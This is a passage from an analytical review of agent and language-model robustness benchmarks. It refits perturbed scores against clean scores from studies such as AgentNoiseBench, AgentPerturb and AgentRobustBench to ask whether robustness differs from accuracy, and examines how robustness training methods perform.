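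Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) disagree most directly with Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. In *Brittlebench*, they call robustness a distinct axis of model behaviour. For each model, they split the variance in right and wrong answers into a part that comes from some questions being harder than others and a part that comes from the same question being answered correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. Wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most open-weight models and over a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

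This split doesn't prove their conclusion. Wording could account for half of a model's variance even if that share were perfectly predictable from the model's accuracy. The commercial models were more accurate overall and had a smaller wording share, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would expect. The wording share also includes any random variation between runs, because Romanou and colleagues ran each question only once per wording.

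Their results for particular kinds of noise are harder to explain by accuracy. They padded prompts with a few extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end. The worst-case drop in performance, averaged over six benchmarks, was 16.5% for Qwen-8b and 7.2% for the smaller Qwen-4b. Typos and other damage to words hurt Qwen-4b more, but by less than one percentage point. If only general ability mattered, it would be odd for the larger model to handle padding so much worse, so the cause is more likely a quirk of how it learned to process prompts.

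### When controlling for accuracy removes robustness

Even if accuracy predicted robustness perfectly, robustness might still not be just accuracy, because a third factor could be raising both. One candidate is the ability to notice and repair mistakes. An agent makes mistakes even under ordinary conditions, so this ability raises its clean score, and it raises the perturbed score more because there are more mistakes to repair.

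For example, suppose three agents know a task equally well. Something goes wrong in 30% of their clean runs and 60% of their perturbed runs, and a run fails unless the agent repairs the problem. The agents differ only in how often they repair problems.

| Problems repaired | Clean score | Perturbed score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% |
| Half | 85% | 70% |
| Four in five | 94% | 88% |

These scores lie exactly on the line P = 2C − 1, so accuracy explains 100% of the variance in perturbed scores and every agent has an effective robustness of zero. Yet the agents differ only in their skill at recovering from trouble, which is what most people mean by robustness. Controlling for accuracy is a mistake here because that skill itself affects accuracy. Statisticians call this overadjustment.

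In practice agents would also differ in knowledge, and then the fitted line would account for only part of the effect of repair skill. Suppose that knowledge a and repair skill s vary independently and by equal amounts, and that on the logit scale the clean score is a + 0.5s and the perturbed score is a + 1.5s − 1. The fitted slope is (1 + 0.5 × 1.5)/(1 + 0.5²) = 1.4. A training method that adds one unit of repair skill raises the perturbed logit by 1.5, but it raises the model's height above the line by only 1.5 − 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A method that adds one unit of knowledge alone lowers the model's height above the line by 0.4, although its repair skill is unchanged.

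The mistake matters most to developers deciding what to train. They could reject a method that does teach recovery, because its gain in clean accuracy appears to account for the whole improvement.

It is unclear whether language models have a general repair skill like this. The nearest evidence comes from reasoning modes, which let a model check its work. Faghih and colleagues found that long reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency on average across six Qwen-3 models. Romanou and colleagues found a much smaller effect on robustness. Step-by-step reasoning in Claude Opus 4.5 corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled, but the average drop under damaged wording only shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points. For GPT-5.4, reasoning left clean accuracy unchanged and appeared to make typos more harmful. A general repair skill should have helped in all three cases.

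Detecting corrupted text may also be easier than processing it accurately. Yadav and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of their four models, and it distinguished corrupted from clean text with at least 93% accuracy for each model. The models still lost accuracy on corrupted text, by different amounts. The classifier's results show that the activations contain information about the corruption, but not that the models use it.

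### How much less measuring?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that extremely strong performance on a task is a sign that a model is ready to be used dependably on it, and that researchers can give robustness less separate attention. Their own results are a reason for caution about the first conclusion. Every model was at least 95% accurate on IMDB, but between 6% and 19% of the reviews, depending on the model, got different answers in different configurations. That may be fine for sorting film reviews, but a clinic that wants the same symptoms to get the same advice would need to know where in that range its model falls, which it can't learn from the model's accuracy.

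A model's accuracy can also hold up while its probability estimates get worse. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested language models on French text with typing errors. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their probability estimates did not always degrade less. For example, the error in Qwen3-32B's probabilities rose more than Qwen3-14B's on one standard measure, even though Qwen3-32B lost less accuracy. Someone who uses those probabilities to decide which cases to send to a human would be worse off than the accuracy suggests.

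The second conclusion is reasonable for a narrow purpose. A separate robustness test will seldom change the choice of model if the task is answering single questions, the expected disturbance is mild rewording, and one candidate is clearly more accurate than the others. The test is most likely to matter when the candidates are close in accuracy, as they often are at the top of a benchmark. It also takes little effort, since rewording a question is only slightly more work than asking it again.

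The advice covers less than the title of their paper suggests. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left closed models out of their own runs because of the cost, although the ToRR results include some from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also warn that their conclusions may not extend to adversarial attacks, to changes that alter a question's meaning, or to tool use. Omitting tool use is a serious gap for anyone testing agents. A reworded question still contains everything the model needs to answer it, but when a tool fails, the agent has to find another way to get what it needs, and single questions can't measure how well it does that.

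## Do agents differ in robustness once clean scores are controlled for?

When a tool fails, an agent has to notice, find another route and still finish the job. Two of the benchmarks that test this report both a clean and a perturbed score for every agent. Wang and colleagues ran 25 agents on their AgentNoiseBench, and Xu and colleagues ran ten on their AgentPerturb. Rabanser and colleagues scored 15 models on robustness measures that are supposed to be independent of accuracy.

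The fits below are new calculations from the tables in the first two papers, because none of these studies fitted a line of perturbed scores against clean ones. Each fit uses all the models in its table as reference models, since agents have no agreed group of ordinary models. Distance from the line therefore means distance from the average behaviour of these agents.

### Twenty-five agents with noisy tools and users

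Wang and colleagues looked for common problems in logs of people using agents. Users are vague, contradict themselves, repeat themselves, go off topic or test the limits of what they can get. Tools fail, return partial or wrong data, add misleading remarks or bury the answer in irrelevant fields.

In one example, a customer asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. The undisturbed tool returns a record for an economy ticket with one bag. Under an execution failure, it returns a "service unavailable" error, and under an erroneous output, it returns a first-class ticket with three bags. An agent that gets the first-class record has no reason to doubt it unless it looks the reservation up again or finds a contradicting record. If some of these tasks are impossible in practice, the most accurate agents can lose the most accuracy on them, and the study will understate their robustness.

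The team tested the agents on a quarter of the tasks in each of τ²-Bench and VitaBench, and on 500 search questions that require facts from several documents. VitaBench's tasks include food deliveries and in-store services. Each agent tried each task four times. Several models appear twice, once with thinking on (the model writes out its reasoning before it acts) and once with it off.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. They report that thinking models were less robust than the others in most scenarios. In the runs they examined, thinking models often treated the noise as a meaningful signal and built a plausible but wrong argument on it. They attribute this to training data that has been cleaned of noise.

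### Fitting the line

To fit a straight line, we need the average clean score, the average perturbed score, and two sums over the 25 agents. With tool noise on τ²-Bench, in percentage points:

1. The average clean score is 63.64 and the average score with tool noise is 41.80.
2. For each agent, square the difference between its clean score and 63.64. The squares add up to 2,548.
3. For each agent, multiply that difference by the difference between its noisy score and 41.80. The products add up to 2,296.
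4. The slope is 2,296/2,548 = 0.901.
5. The line has to pass through the two averages, so the intercept is 41.80 − 0.901 × 63.64, or about −15.6.

The expected score under tool noise is therefore 0.90 × clean score − 15.6 (r² = 0.84). The same steps give the other four lines.

| Benchmark and noise | Slope | Intercept | r² | Typical distance from the line | Average distance of thinking models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
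| τ²-Bench, tools | 0.90 | −15.6 | 0.84 | 4.1 points | +1.3 |
| τ²-Bench, users | 0.92 | −2.4 | 0.93 | 2.6 points | +0.7 |
| VitaBench, tools | 0.97 | −8.4 | 0.83 | 3.6 points | +0.7 |
| VitaBench, users | 0.84 | −1.4 | 0.88 | 2.5 points | +0.9 |
| Search questions, tools | 0.72 | +3.0 | 0.91 | 2.1 points | −0.7 |

These lines use plain percentages because few of the scores are near 0 or 100. On the logit scale, the r² for tool noise on τ²-Bench is slightly lower, at 0.81, and the same agents stand out.

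Noise in the clean scores lowers the slope of a line like this, but only by about 2% here, because the clean scores of the 25 agents have a standard deviation of about 10 points and the average of four runs is typically off by 1 or 2 points.

Tool noise lowered the agents' τ²-Bench scores by 22 points on average, and user noise lowered them by 7. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often repair a clumsy request from its general knowledge, whereas a tool's output may be its only evidence about the state of a booking. Tool noise also leaves more scatter around the line. Random variation between runs would put a typical agent about 1.7 points from its expected score. The actual distance is 4.1 points with noisy tools, so most of that scatter needs another explanation. With noisy users it is 2.6 points, not far above what random variation alone would produce.

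### Are thinking models less robust?

The study's main results don't show thinking models falling below the line. Their average distance from it is positive in four of the five fits and never exceeds 1.3 points in either direction.

Thinking models don't do badly by relative drop either. With noisy tools, they lost 31% of their successes on τ²-Bench, compared with 38% for the other models. On VitaBench the figures were 20% and 26%. Thinking models lost more only on the search questions, at 22% against 18%.

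Thinking models have smaller relative drops mostly because their clean scores are higher. On τ²-Bench, an agent on the line loses 20 points if its clean score is 47 and 24 points if it is 87, so the loss falls from 43% to 28% of the clean score. Thinking models had an average clean score of 69, ten points above the others, which would make them look more robust even if thinking did nothing for robustness.

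A single line can also attribute an effect of thinking to clean scores. To check this, we can fit two parallel lines, one for thinking models and one for non-thinking models. On τ²-Bench with noisy tools, the thinking models' line is 2.9 points higher, with a standard error of 1.8. This difference is too uncertain to count as an advantage, and it doesn't support the claim that thinking models are at a disadvantage.

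Pairs of the same or closely related models give a cleaner comparison because they share most of their training. The table shows what changed on τ²-Bench with thinking on. The expected change is 0.90 times the change in clean score, and the last column is the change in effective robustness.

| Model | Change in clean score | Change in score with tool noise | Expected change | Change in effective robustness |
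|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +30 | +22 | +27.0 | −5.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | +12 | +9 | +10.8 | −1.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | +8 | +7 | +7.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +4 | +5 | +3.6 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +2 | +9 | +1.8 | +7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2 | 0 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | +1 | +8 | +0.9 | +7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1 | 0 | +0.9 | −0.9 |

Thinking never lowered a model's score with noisy tools and raised it by 7.5 points on average, of which higher clean scores account for 6.8. On average, then, thinking helped mostly by making the models better at the tasks, but the models differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6 hardly improved on clean tasks but gained 8 or 9 points when the tools were noisy. Qwen3-Max improved by 30 points on clean tasks and lost part of that gain under noise, which fits Wang and colleagues' account of a model that reasons its way into believing bad data.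 They may be right about Qwen3-Max, but the Claude and GLM results are hard to reconcile with their account as a general rule.

### Which differences hold up

With noisy tools on τ²-Bench, o3 is furthest from the line. Its clean score of 70 gives an expected score of 47.5, but it scored 57, which is 9.5 points above the line. Qwen3-Max with thinking scored 56, which is 6.9 points below its expected score of 62.9. Random variation between runs would typically shift these distances by 1 or 2 points, so it is unlikely to explain either.

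The choice of tasks could still be responsible, so it helps to check whether the same agents stand out on other tasks. The agents' distances from the line under tool noise on τ²-Bench and VitaBench have a correlation of 0.52. With 25 independent agents, a correlation that strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The agents aren't fully independent, since some are two versions of one model, but the pattern is easy to see in individual cases. On VitaBench, o3 is 5.8 points above the line and DeepSeek-R1 is 6.6 above, compared with 4.8 above for DeepSeek-R1 on τ²-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking is almost 6 points below on both. On the search questions the match is weaker, with a correlation of 0.26. Qwen3-Max with thinking is below the line there too, by 5.2 points, but o3 is 1 point below.

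Agents that cope well with noisy tools don't reliably cope well with noisy users. On τ²-Bench, agents' distances from the line under the two kinds of noise correlate at only 0.25, and most of that comes from o3, which did well on both. Qwen3-Max with thinking was within 0.1 points of the line under user noise. The distances under user noise also correlate weakly between τ²-Bench and VitaBench (0.20). So the evidence for real differences in robustness is decent for tool noise but weak for user noise.

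The result for o3 is odd because Wang and colleagues name o3 as their example of the reference agent they used to tune the noise, which should have made it look unusually fragile. If they did use o3, its true advantage may be larger than 9.5 points.

Some of the data also look duplicated, which is more worrying. In the breakdown by type of noise, all 16 models listed score the same on airline tasks with ambiguous users as with misleading tool output, to within 0.1 points. These should be separate experiments, and 16 ties are very unlikely to be a coincidence. In the results for one of the two search datasets, GPT-3.5-turbo and two DeepSeek models have identical rows. Somebody probably copied numbers into the wrong place. The fits above use only the main table, where no such duplication is apparent, but it could contain similar errors.

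### Ten models in one scaffold

Xu and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, all in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a scaffold built mainly for coding. If a perturbation deletes something from the task, the agent can recover by asking a simulated user for it.

Of the study's two benchmarks, Toolathlon marks each task as a success or a failure, while APEX-Agents gives partial credit. The study reports only the 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks for which all runs finished within the computing budget, a selection that may favour short tasks.

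Xu and colleagues measure robustness by relative drop, arguing that dividing by the clean score stops weak models from appearing robust merely because their scores have little room to fall. They compare these drops with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of general ability, and conclude that more capable models tend to be more robust, though the trend is weak.

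The same fitting steps give these lines:

- Toolathlon: expected score = 1.04 × clean score − 7.6, with an r² of 0.95.
- APEX-Agents: expected score = 0.80 × clean score − 1.1, with an r² of 0.50.

| Model | Toolathlon clean | Toolathlon perturbed | Points lost | Relative drop | Distance from Toolathlon line | Distance from APEX-Agents line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.0 | 29.7 | 4.3 | 12.6% | +1.9 | +13.5 |
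| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0 | 28.3 | 3.7 | 11.6% | +2.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.0 | 24.1 | 7.9 | 24.7% | −1.6 | +14.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 28.1% | −2.7 | +8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.0 | 21.4 | 6.6 | 23.6% | −0.1 | −22.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 24.0 | 16.4 | 7.6 | 31.7% | −1.0 | +5.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.0 | 18.7 | 5.3 | 22.1% | +1.3 | −10.3 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 16.0 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 48.1% | −0.7 | +4.1 |
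| GLM-5.2 | 16.0 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 55.6% | −1.9 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 12.0 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 40.8% | +2.2 | −13.6 |

### When everyone loses the same number of points

A slope of 1.04 on Toolathlon means that the models lost nearly the same number of points whatever their clean scores. The average loss was 6.6 points. If every model had lost exactly that, the relative drop would have been 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55% for Qwen3.8-Max, solely because their clean scores differ.

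The real data are close to this. Across the ten models, the clean score has a correlation of −0.85 with the relative drop, but only −0.17 with the absolute drop. On Toolathlon, dividing by the clean score introduces a strong dependence on that score, although the division was meant to remove its influence.

This changes some of the paper's conclusions. Xu and colleagues describe GLM-5.2 as the least robust model on Toolathlon and Kimi-K3 as middling, but GLM-5.2 lost 8.9 points and Kimi-K3 lost 9.0, and Kimi-K3 did slightly worse relative to the line. They also report that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, which rank highest on the Intelligence Index, had less than half the average degradation of the other seven models. On Toolathlon, the average relative drop was 17% for those three and 35% for the others, but the average losses in points were closer, at 5.7 and 7.0.

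The link between general ability and robustness also weakens. On Toolathlon, Intelligence Index scores correlate at 0.38 with a smaller relative drop and at 0.25 with height above the line. On APEX-Agents, the correlations are 0.28 and 0.24. With ten models, chance alone often produces correlations up to about 0.6, so even the larger figures are weak evidence of a link. Xu and colleagues report that none of their tests reached significance.

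Someone who trusts relative drops could reply that an ordinary agent may lose a fixed share of its successes, and that the strong models on Toolathlon lose a smaller share because capability brought robustness with it. The fitted line can't refute this, since it is fitted to all the models and any trend they share becomes part of the baseline. The line shows only that once we know a model's clean score on Toolathlon, its perturbed score adds almost no information about the model. Whether we say that strong models are more robust or that they merely started higher depends on which loss we count as ordinary.

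An r² of 0.95 is also higher than one should expect from 25 tasks with a single clean run each. Luck in the clean run could easily shift a score of 25 by 8 or 9 points, yet the typical distance from the line is only 2. Each model may succeed or fail on the same tasks almost every time, in which case its score would change little between runs. The ten data points may also have fallen close to the line by chance, and more runs would show more scatter.

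### The outliers on APEX-Agents

On APEX-Agents, the clean score leaves half of the variation unexplained, so the paper's claim that clean scores don't characterise robustness fits this benchmark well. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are about 14 points above the line, while Qwen3.8-Max is 14 below it and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 22 below.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score, 88, but fell to 47 under perturbation. Because it is also one of the reference models, it pulls the fitted line towards itself. A line fitted to the other nine has a slope of 1.05 and an r² of 0.74, and predicts a perturbed score of 77 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30 points above its actual score.

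A lucky clean run is an unlikely explanation. A perturbed score of 47 would be ordinary on the original line only if the model's true clean score were about 60. A clean score of 88 is equivalent to solving 22 of 25 tasks, and a model with a true rate of 60% would do that well only about once in 400 attempts. Any of the ten models could have had the lucky run, but it is still unlikely.

However, another figure in the paper is hard to reconcile with such a large fall. Xu and colleagues read the full record of every case in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the clean task and failed on a perturbed version, and they count 20 on Toolathlon and 10 on APEX-Agents. The Toolathlon count makes sense, because a loss of 6.6 points over 300 perturbed runs is about 20 runs. On APEX-Agents, though, a loss of 41 points over 300 runs is equivalent to about 123 successes. Partial credit could explain the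 gap if most of the damage consisted of reports that became half right, but there would have to be a lot of them. Until someone explains the difference, the 41-point fall is one of the least secure results in the study, as well as the most dramatic.

The distances on APEX-Agents don't predict those on Toolathlon. The correlation is −0.23, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is almost exactly on the Toolathlon line. This may be partly because changed procedures and added irrelevant material did the most harm on APEX-Agents, while deleting information from the user's request did the most harm on Toolathlon. An agent that is easily distracted by an out-of-date procedure but good at asking for a missing detail would look fragile on APEX-Agents and robust on Toolathlon.

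The records of those 30 failures suggest that a more robust agent would check more often for errors in what it is given. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it didn't suspect in any of the 30 that someone had altered its instructions, notes or tools. The most common first mistake, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the answer. These are all failures of one model, so they don't show that robust agents check more often. Testing that would require comparing them with runs in which other models survived the same perturbations.

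A fit of perturbed on clean scores also can't reveal a loss of efficiency. Hunyuan-3-High is close to the fitted line on both benchmarks, but under perturbation its successful runs used 73% more tokens on average, and its successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The typical successful run used about as many tokens as before, so a small number of very long runs caused the increase. A company paying by the token would care about that increase.

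### Ratios that are supposed to ignore accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tried to build the correction for accuracy into the measure. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). They used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed an audit and 165 questions from GAIA, which an assistant has to answer by browsing the web, reading files or running code. Each model attempted each task five times.

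Robustness is one of four parts of what they call reliability, along with consistency between runs, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. Their main finding is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. That finding uses an average of consistency, predictability and robustness, so it doesn't show how robustness alone has changed. In their breakdown, robustness on GAIA is among the few measures that improved noticeably with newer and more accurate models.

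The study measures robustness with the capped retention ratio. Whether this ratio is independent of accuracy depends on how ordinary agents behave. In the τ²-Bench fit, an agent exactly on the line for tool noise keeps 57% of a clean score of 47 and 72% of a clean score of 87. Its ratio rises by 15 points although its effective robustness is zero throughout. If the agents in this study behave the same way, part of any improvement in their robustness scores reflects only higher accuracy.

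The problem is small when the perturbation is mild, as two of the three were. Most models had ratios close to 1 for injected tool faults and for changed data formats. Rabanser and colleagues call these ceiling effects and say their perturbations cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

This appears to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that outright tool failures did more damage than any other kind of tool noise. One possible reason is that Rabanser and colleagues injected temporary faults, which an agent can often get past by calling the tool again, and they report that most models recovered reliably. Another clue comes from Xu and colleagues' tests of Hunyuan-3-High, where a false tool description lowered the success rate by 21 points and removing the tool lowered it by only 5. A missing tool is obvious and the agent looks for a substitute, but a false description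 produces no error message. The exact sizes are uncertain because there were 19 cases of each kind, but the results suggest that tests with obvious, temporary faults are too easy to separate robust agents from fragile ones.

Reworded instructions were a better test. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, but on GAIA several lost a lot, and the ratio varied widely between models. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom the agent has. A customer-service agent can call only a few tools, so it usually takes the same actions even if it slightly misreads a request. On GAIA, an agent that slightly misreads a question can run a different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake. They also found no consistent relation between robustness and how hard the GAIA questions were, which they take as a sign that robustness may depend more on how a model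 was built and trained than on its skill at a particular task.

That is suggestive, but the study didn't compare models with equal accuracy. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online version of the study, lists each agent's accuracy beside its scores for faults, changed structure and reworded prompts, which are the figures needed to fit paraphrase scores against accuracy. With only 26 airline tasks, that fit would be noisy, so GAIA would be the better place to start.

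### Agents with equal clean scores

Rabanser and colleagues use a comparison to fairness to answer the objection that separate reliability tests will become redundant as agents grow more capable. A classifier that is never wrong can't treat any group unfairly, but we still need to check real classifiers for bias. They add that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, so it may be a long time before accuracy alone guarantees reliability.

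Their main argument compares two equally accurate agents. One fails on the same tasks every time, and the other fails on different tasks in each run. The first is easier to deploy because its owners can find its weak spots and send those cases to a person. This is a convincing argument for measuring consistency. On robustness, they say only that an accurate model can degrade sharply when its input changes a little, which doesn't show that equally accurate agents often differ in robustness.

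The τ²-Bench results contain four pairs of agents with identical clean scores, which allow a direct check.

| Agents | Clean score of both | Scores with tool noise | Scores with user noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GLM-4.5 with thinking | 70 | 57 and 49 | 68 and 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 37 and 28 | 46 and 46 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking | 56 | 30 and 31 | 50 and 50 |
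| GLM-4.6 without thinking and LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74 | 48 and 48 | 64 and 62 |

Two of the pairs are nearly tied under both kinds of noise. In the other two, the agents differ by 8 or 9 points when the tools are noisy, much more than scores would vary between reruns.

Among all 25 agents, clean scores range from 47 to 87 and scores with tool noise from 28 to 61. Qwen3-Max with thinking had the best clean score but scored 56 under tool noise, where GPT-5.2 was best at 61 and o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking tied for second at 57. Choosing by clean score alone would therefore give an agent 5 points below the best under tool noise, but the best agent under user noise, where Qwen3-Max scored 78. A company whose tools rarely fail could reasonably skip testing with tool noise, but one whose agent depends on an unreliable booking system should choose by the scores under tool noise.

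## Does robustness training add more than accuracy?

A developer whose agent copes badly with faulty tools can train it on faulty tools. If the perturbed score then rises, the agent may have become better at the tasks in general, for example by learning to read refund policies more carefully, which helps with or without faults. Or it may have learned something that mainly helps when tools are faulty, such as looking up a record again when a tool returns an odd answer.

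The formula that splits an image classifier's net gain also applies here. The change in perturbed score equals the change predicted from the clean score plus the change in effective robustness. Training studies seldom include enough models to fit a baseline trend, so the calculations below instead assume that an ordinary improvement multiplies the odds of success by the same factor with and without the disturbance, which means equal gains on the logit scale.

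### Noise inside the model

In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) perturb the model itself and leave the tools, users and tasks unchanged. Companies often shrink a model before deploying it, either by pruning (deleting parts of it) or by quantization (storing its weights in fewer bits). This can make agents perform much worse. Removing 20% of a small agent's feed-forward channels cut its success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 57% to 2%.

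These channels are the intermediate numbers that each layer of the model computes on the way to its output. The team's training method, SPrPO, multiplies each channel by 1 + ξ, where ξ is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. The spread of that curve differs between channels:

σ = ρ × m / √S

Here ρ sets the overall noise level, m estimates how much the agent is currently improving, and S measures how strongly the training objective reacts to noise in that channel. Each round of training has three steps:

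1. Draw the noise, let the agent attempt a batch of tasks with the noise switched on, and score the attempts.
2. Adjust the weights to make the successful actions more likely, with the same noise still on.
3. Replay the batch once to estimate m and S for the next round.

Sensitive channels therefore get less noise. The team wanted this because one wrong action early in a long task can ruin the whole attempt.

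They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, three times with SPrPO and three times without noise. These are some of the results on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as putting two bars of soap in the garbage can:

| Test condition | Trained without noise | SPrPO | Gain in points | Gain on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.59 | 91.85 | 4.26 | 0.47 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.20 | 64.96 | 75.91 | 10.95 | 0.53 |
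| 4% of channels dropped at random | 63.50 | 73.36 | 9.86 | 0.46 |
| 5% of channels dropped at random | 54.62 | 64.60 | 9.98 | 0.42 |
| 20% of channels pruned | 41.73 | 47.08 | 5.35 | 0.22 |

The team points out that SPrPO agents also keep a larger share of their clean score, 82.6% against 74.2% under the strongest Gaussian noise. But the clean odds of success rose from 7.1 to 11.3, a factor of 1.6. Multiplying the old odds under noise, 1.85, by the same factor gives an expected score of 74.7%, and the actual score was 75.9%. With 5% of channels dropped, the expected score is 65.8% and the actual score was 64.6%. Both differences are smaller than those that variation between training runs would produce. SPrPO improved the household agent's clean score, and that improvement accounts for nearly all of its advantage under Gaussian noise and dropout.

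SPrPO may still have taught some robustness. A single skill could have raised both the clean and noisy scores, and controlling for accuracy would then remove the effect we want to measure. In one task that both agents could solve without noise, the ordinary agent failed under noise because it kept leaving out markers that its commands need. If it sometimes made the same mistake in clean runs, training that fixed the mistake would raise the clean score too.

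The other training methods in the study show that robustness can change without accuracy. SAM, which pushes the channels in whichever direction hurts the agent most, had a clean score of 86.9%, almost the same as ordinary training. After four-bit quantization, it scored 59.6% and the ordinary agent 47.8%, but after pruning 20% of channels, it scored 22.0% and the ordinary agent 41.7%. Accuracy explains neither difference. Training with equal noise on every channel added 7.3 points under Gaussian noise, the disturbance it used, and only 1.5 points on clean tasks, but it also did much worse than ordinary training after heavy pruning.

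ALFWorld also has 134 out-of-distribution test tasks, which differ from the training tasks. On these, SPrPO gained 0.33 on the logit scale in clean runs, 0.50 under the strongest Gaussian noise and 0.31 with 5% dropout, so only the Gaussian noise result hints at a robustness gain beyond the accuracy gain. SPrPO agents scored 4.5 points lower on these unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, and ordinary agents scored 3.0 points lower. The difference is only about two tasks, but it gives no sign that agents more resistant to internal noise are also more resistant to new situations.

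The WebShop results are much more favourable. SPrPO raised the clean score only from 57.0% to 60.0%, which predicts a rise from 18.7% to 20.7% under the strongest Gaussian noise. The actual score was 30.1%. A variant that protected sensitive channels more strongly allows a closer comparison, because its clean score of 57.4% nearly equals that of ordinary training. It scored 26.8% under the same noise and 52.4% after six-bit quantization, compared with 18.7% and 45.2% for ordinary training. With three training runs each, the noise gap is about 2.5 times its standard error and the quantization gap is less certain.

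So the same method mostly raised accuracy on one benchmark and mostly raised robustness on the other. Neither result says anything about failing tools.

### Training on misleading tools

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does disturb the tools. It tests 21 models on 199 short tasks, each of which requires the model to call the right tool with the right inputs, and then alters the tasks in 22 ways. Some changes reword the request or add decoy tools. Others give tools misleading names, such as a "budget" tool whose description lists a higher price. In the rest, the model's first tool call returns an error, and the model gets one more turn.

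The training method ToolRL-DR uses domain randomization, a robotics technique that varies training conditions widely so that real conditions are likely to fall within the range. It follows an existing recipe for training tool use but replaces the 4,000 clean examples with altered ones, deliberately leaving out tool errors. The natural comparison is the same 3-billion-parameter model trained by the same recipe on clean examples.

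| Test | Before tool training | Trained on clean examples | ToolRL-DR | Gain over clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 60.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 | +0.5 |
| Typos and rewordings | 59.4 | 61.8 | 63.4 | +1.6 |
| Decoy tools | 41.3 | 49.5 | 49.6 | +0.1 |
| Misleading names and descriptions | 16.2 | 18.8 | 31.2 | +12.4 |
| Tool errors | 37.1 | 32.3 | 41.2 | +8.9 |
| All 22 perturbations | 39.0 | 40.4 | 46.3 | +5.9 |

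The gain on clean tasks is one task out of 199, so higher clean accuracy explains almost none of the 5.9-point gain under perturbation. Nearly all of that gain comes from better performance under misleading labels and tool errors. Training on decoy tools brought no improvement over training on clean examples.

Even the gain on misleading labels varies with the type of label. When a decoy's name suggested a low price, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 46.1%. When the correct tool had an abbreviated name, accuracy rose only from 6.9% to 11.8%, and some of those tasks are questionable. In one, a user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the benchmark counts a call to "country_info.capital" as wrong because its listed answer is "cou_info.cap".

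The gain on tool errors is the most interesting, since the training contained no such errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to persistence. Over 1,194 tests, the model gave up without calling a tool about 240 times, down from 380, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. This is a real change in behaviour, but the scoring favours it. A model gets full credit for repeating the right call even after an invalid-credentials error, when a sensible agent might report the problem instead.

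Compared with the untrained model, training on clean examples raised the clean score by 3 points but lowered accuracy after tool errors by almost 5. More than half of ToolRL-DR's 8.9-point gain therefore recovers accuracy that clean training had lost. Relative to the untrained model, ToolRL-DR gained 0.17 on the logit scale after tool errors and 0.15 on clean tasks, which is consistent with a general improvement. Its advantage on misleading labels is still clear in this comparison.

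A baseline trend can also be fitted to 19 of the study's 21 models, leaving out the two ToolRL-DR versions. The fitted straight line gives an expected perturbed score of 0.83 × clean score − 11.4, in percentage points, with an r² of 0.64. The clean-trained version is 1.3 points below the line and ToolRL-DR is 4.2 points above it. A typical model is about 4 points from the line, so ToolRL-DR wouldn't stand out among unrelated models. The 5.5-point difference between the two versions, relative to the line, is much better evidence that the altered examples had an effect.

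### Training on noisy users and tools

Chen, Cai and colleagues train agents on longer conversations in *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026). Their method, NoisyAgent, adds vague or contradictory users and unreliable tools to the training tasks. The agent attempts each task 64 times, with noise in at most half of the attempts. When the gap in success between clean and noisy attempts falls below 5 points, the program makes the noise harder and more frequent.

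That rule has the usual weakness of an absolute drop. An agent that solves only 4% of the clean tasks can't have a gap of 5 points, so the rule would count it as already adapted.

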